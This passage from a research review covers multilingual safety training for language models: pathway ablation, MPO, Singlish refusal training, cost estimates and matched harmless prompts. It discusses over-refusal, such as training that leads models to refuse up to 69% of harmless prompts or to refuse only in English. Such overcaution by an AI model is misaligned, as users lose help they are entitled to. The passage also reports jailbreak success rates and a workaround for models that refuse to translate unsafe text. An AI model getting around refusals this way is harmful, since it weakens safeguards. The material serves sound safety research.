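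To test whether the shared pathways matter, Miao and colleagues replaced the activity of the neurons in these pathways with its average on harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the average attack success rate on MultiJail's non-English prompts from 43.9% to 79.0%. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways left it at 44.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose only from 43.9% to 53.7%, so the shared pathways seem less important in that model.

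Miao and colleagues then fine-tuned only the parameters in the English safety pathway, less than 1% of the model. The training data were harmful English prompts with safe answers, along with translations of both. Their mathematical argument explains why the translations might help. Suppose that one training step updates the shared parameters, and let $g_E$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the safety loss for English and for the target language. The change in the target-language loss is approximately

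$$\Delta L_T \approx -\eta\left(g_T \cdot g_E + \alpha \lVert g_T \rVert^2\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\alpha$ is the weight given to target-language examples. The first term is the contribution of the English examples, which reduces the loss only if the two gradients point in similar directions. The second term comes from the target-language examples and always reduces the loss, provided that the step is small enough for the approximation to hold.

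The following attack success rates fit this argument. AdvBench-x is another set of translated harmful prompts, and both columns average over several languages.

| Model | Training examples | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | English | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | English and translations | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 22.8% | 15.2% |
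| Qwen3-8B | English | 5.9% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | English and translations | 1.8% | 8.3% |

Gemma got most of its improvement from the English examples. In Qwen they appear to have made MultiJail results worse, but another table in the paper gives a different starting rate for the untrained model, 28.1%, with the same 8.3% after full training, so English training may have helped slightly. Either way, adding translations made a large difference, though it also increased the number of training examples.

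The need for target-language examples fits the evidence from Wang and colleagues that models often separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English.

These examples do not have to cover every language. Miao and colleagues retrained Gemma five times, each time leaving out one language and testing on it. The average attack success rate on MultiJail in the omitted languages still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

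### MPO and the choice of judge

MPO, a training method that Weixiang Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses English as an anchor. It trains a model to keep the gap between its scores for a safe and an unsafe answer similar across languages. Reviews differ on how much data MPO needs. Lemofouet and colleagues write that it does not require preference pairs in every target language, while Miao and colleagues group it with methods that generally need many high-quality answers in each one.

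Two evaluations of MPO on Llama-3.1-8B produced very different results. Miao and colleagues report that it lowered the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 34.9% to 6.2%, compared with 4.6% for their own method. Neuwinger and colleagues measured a rate of 3.9% for a publicly released MPO model, slightly above the 3.3% for the original Llama.

The starting rates differ about tenfold, although both studies tested the same model on the same collection of prompts. The averages cover different languages, but even in English the rate was 14.6% in one study and 1.6% in the other. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers, while Neuwinger and colleagues used a specialised safety model and warn that their figures are not comparable with published ones. The choice of judge probably explains much of the difference. Comparing attack success rates across studies therefore can't establish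 which training method is best.

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a RefusEU model, which complied with almost none of the MultiJail prompts, even in languages far from its European training data. They don't report how often it refused harmless prompts. A model trained only to refuse harmful prompts may get this result partly by refusing too much.

### Refusals that made models less safe

Training on refusals can also make models less safe. Max Zhang and colleagues (2026) used about 28,000 multilingual harmful prompts to train three small chat models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. The share of unsafe answers on MultiJail rose in all three models, by up to 16.6 percentage points.

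Lemofouet and colleagues, whose review includes the experiment, attribute the rise to the effect of ambiguous refusals in borderline cases on the smaller models. Filtering out those answers reduced the damage. Each training example therefore needs a correctly labelled prompt and an answer that clearly shows what the model should do.

### Singlish as the closest case

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) used a form of refusal training on naturally mixed language. They trained a model for Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore with influences from Malay, Tamil and several varieties of Chinese. Singlish has its own grammar and vocabulary, so it isn't simply English with foreign words inserted, but the training text came from people writing to one another on local internet forums.

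Lim and colleagues placed the forum posts in conversational prompts and had GPT-4o write refusals for the unsafe ones, using a list of harmful Singlish terms. They fine-tuned SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages, and tested it on 25,000 other prompts from the same collection.

They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates good answers, with two kinds of preference training, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). DPO needs a good and a bad answer to each prompt, and they had such pairs only for unsafe prompts. KTO needs only one answer per prompt, labelled good or bad, so they could also use harmless prompts with helpful answers.

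| Training | Preference data | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | none | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| SFT, then KTO | unsafe and harmless | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | unsafe only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | unsafe only | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| DPO | unsafe only | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |

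The abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of about 83%. The 99% figure matches the refusal rate instead. If 99.6% of the answers were refusals and 8.7% were toxic, at least 8.3% must have been counted as both. One of the two classifiers was probably wrong about these answers. For example, the toxicity classifier may have flagged refusals that repeated an offensive word.

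Leaving harmless prompts out of the preference data had a much larger effect than the choice between KTO and DPO. Without them, refusing more often always improves the training score, so training doesn't penalize the model for refusing harmless prompts. Developers using DPO can avoid this by also supplying pairs for harmless prompts, as Neuwinger and colleagues did.

The best Singlish model also became less toxic in standard English, with its rate on the TOXIGEN test falling from 19.5% to 5.9%. Lim and colleagues did not test Malay, Tamil or Chinese prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to the other languages that shaped Singlish. It also used only natural text, and text generated by a dictionary program might not have produced the same result.

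### The cost of 2,000 prompts in 44 languages

Suppose that a developer has 2,000 harmful English prompts, as Neuwinger and colleagues did, and wants to protect speakers of 43 other languages.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translate every prompt once | 2,000 × 43 | 86,000 translations |
| Keep the English originals as well | 2,000 × 44 | 88,000 prompts |
| Use three templates with five fillings each | 88,000 × 15 | up to 1,320,000 prompts |
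| Mix every English prompt once using dictionaries | 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 mixed prompts |
| Mix every prompt with each language using aligned words | 2,000 × 43 | 86,000 translations and 86,000 mixed prompts |

Dictionary mixing is by far the cheapest method, but it gives the model much less practice in each language. If the prompts average 20 words and the program replaces 40% of them, one pass contains 16,000 foreign words. Split among 43 languages, that is about 370 words each, compared with roughly 40,000 each from a full translation. Making new mixes for every pass would narrow the gap, but closing it would take more than 100 passes.

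Mixing by aligned words saves nothing on translation, and a developer who has paid for the translations could train on them directly.

Checking the data may take more work than producing it. At one minute per prompt, reviewing 86,000 translations would take over 1,400 hours. Automatic filtering can reduce both errors and the amount of data. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

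That experiment, from *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), also shows a simple way around language models' refusals to translate unsafe text. A guard model identified the unsafe examples, about 5% of the data. Google's translation service translated these, and a language model translated the rest.

### Meaning and grammar

Full translation is more likely than dictionary replacement to preserve the harm in a prompt, because it avoids most errors in word sense. It can still lose harms that depend on culture, and it usually keeps English examples and institutions. Templates with local terms partly solve this. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, prompts with local terms and prompts with generic ones broke the models' safety about equally often, but the requests that succeeded overlapped by less than half.

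Translation also gives the model practice with the target language's grammar, which dictionary replacement in English prompts does not. Even Kabir and colleagues, who kept Bangla as the matrix language, acknowledge that their program does not reproduce the grammar of natural switching. But translated prompts give the model no practice with switching between languages.

In the BabyLM and SynCS pretraining experiments, mixing generally worked better than adding translations to the original text. This only indirectly supports mixed refusal training, because those models had no refusal training.

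### The language of the refusal

Developers have to choose a language for the refusal when a prompt is mixed, whereas the right language is usually obvious when the prompt is fully translated. If refusals followed the matrix language, English prompts with some words replaced from a dictionary would all be paired with English refusals. A model trained this way might learn to refuse a mostly Hausa request in English too.

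Some models already behave like this. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, the safest model they tested, nearly always refused with the same short English sentence, whatever language the user wrote in. Such a refusal prevents harm but may be useless to someone who reads no English, especially if the request concerned self-harm and called for advice as well.

Refusal rates can't detect this problem. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which introduces a Hausa preference dataset, found high refusal rates in every model it tested, including an untrained one that could not write fluent Hausa. The study concludes that the boundary between safe and unsafe requests transfers more easily than the language skill needed to explain a refusal. Native speakers would therefore also have to read the refusals.

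### Matched harmless prompts

Both methods need harmless prompts in the same form as the harmful ones. If a developer mixes languages only in harmful prompts, the model can lower its training loss by treating any foreign word as a sign of danger. It would then refuse ordinary questions from bilingual users. The same could happen with translation if all the Swahili prompts were harmful.

Templates make such pairs easy to produce, because the harmful and harmless versions differ only in the words that fill the slots. A developer could adapt the templates for mixed text by translating the template but filling the slots in English, or the reverse. "How do I get baby formula through airport security?" would then switch languages at the same points as its harmful counterpart, so the model would have to tell the two apart by meaning.
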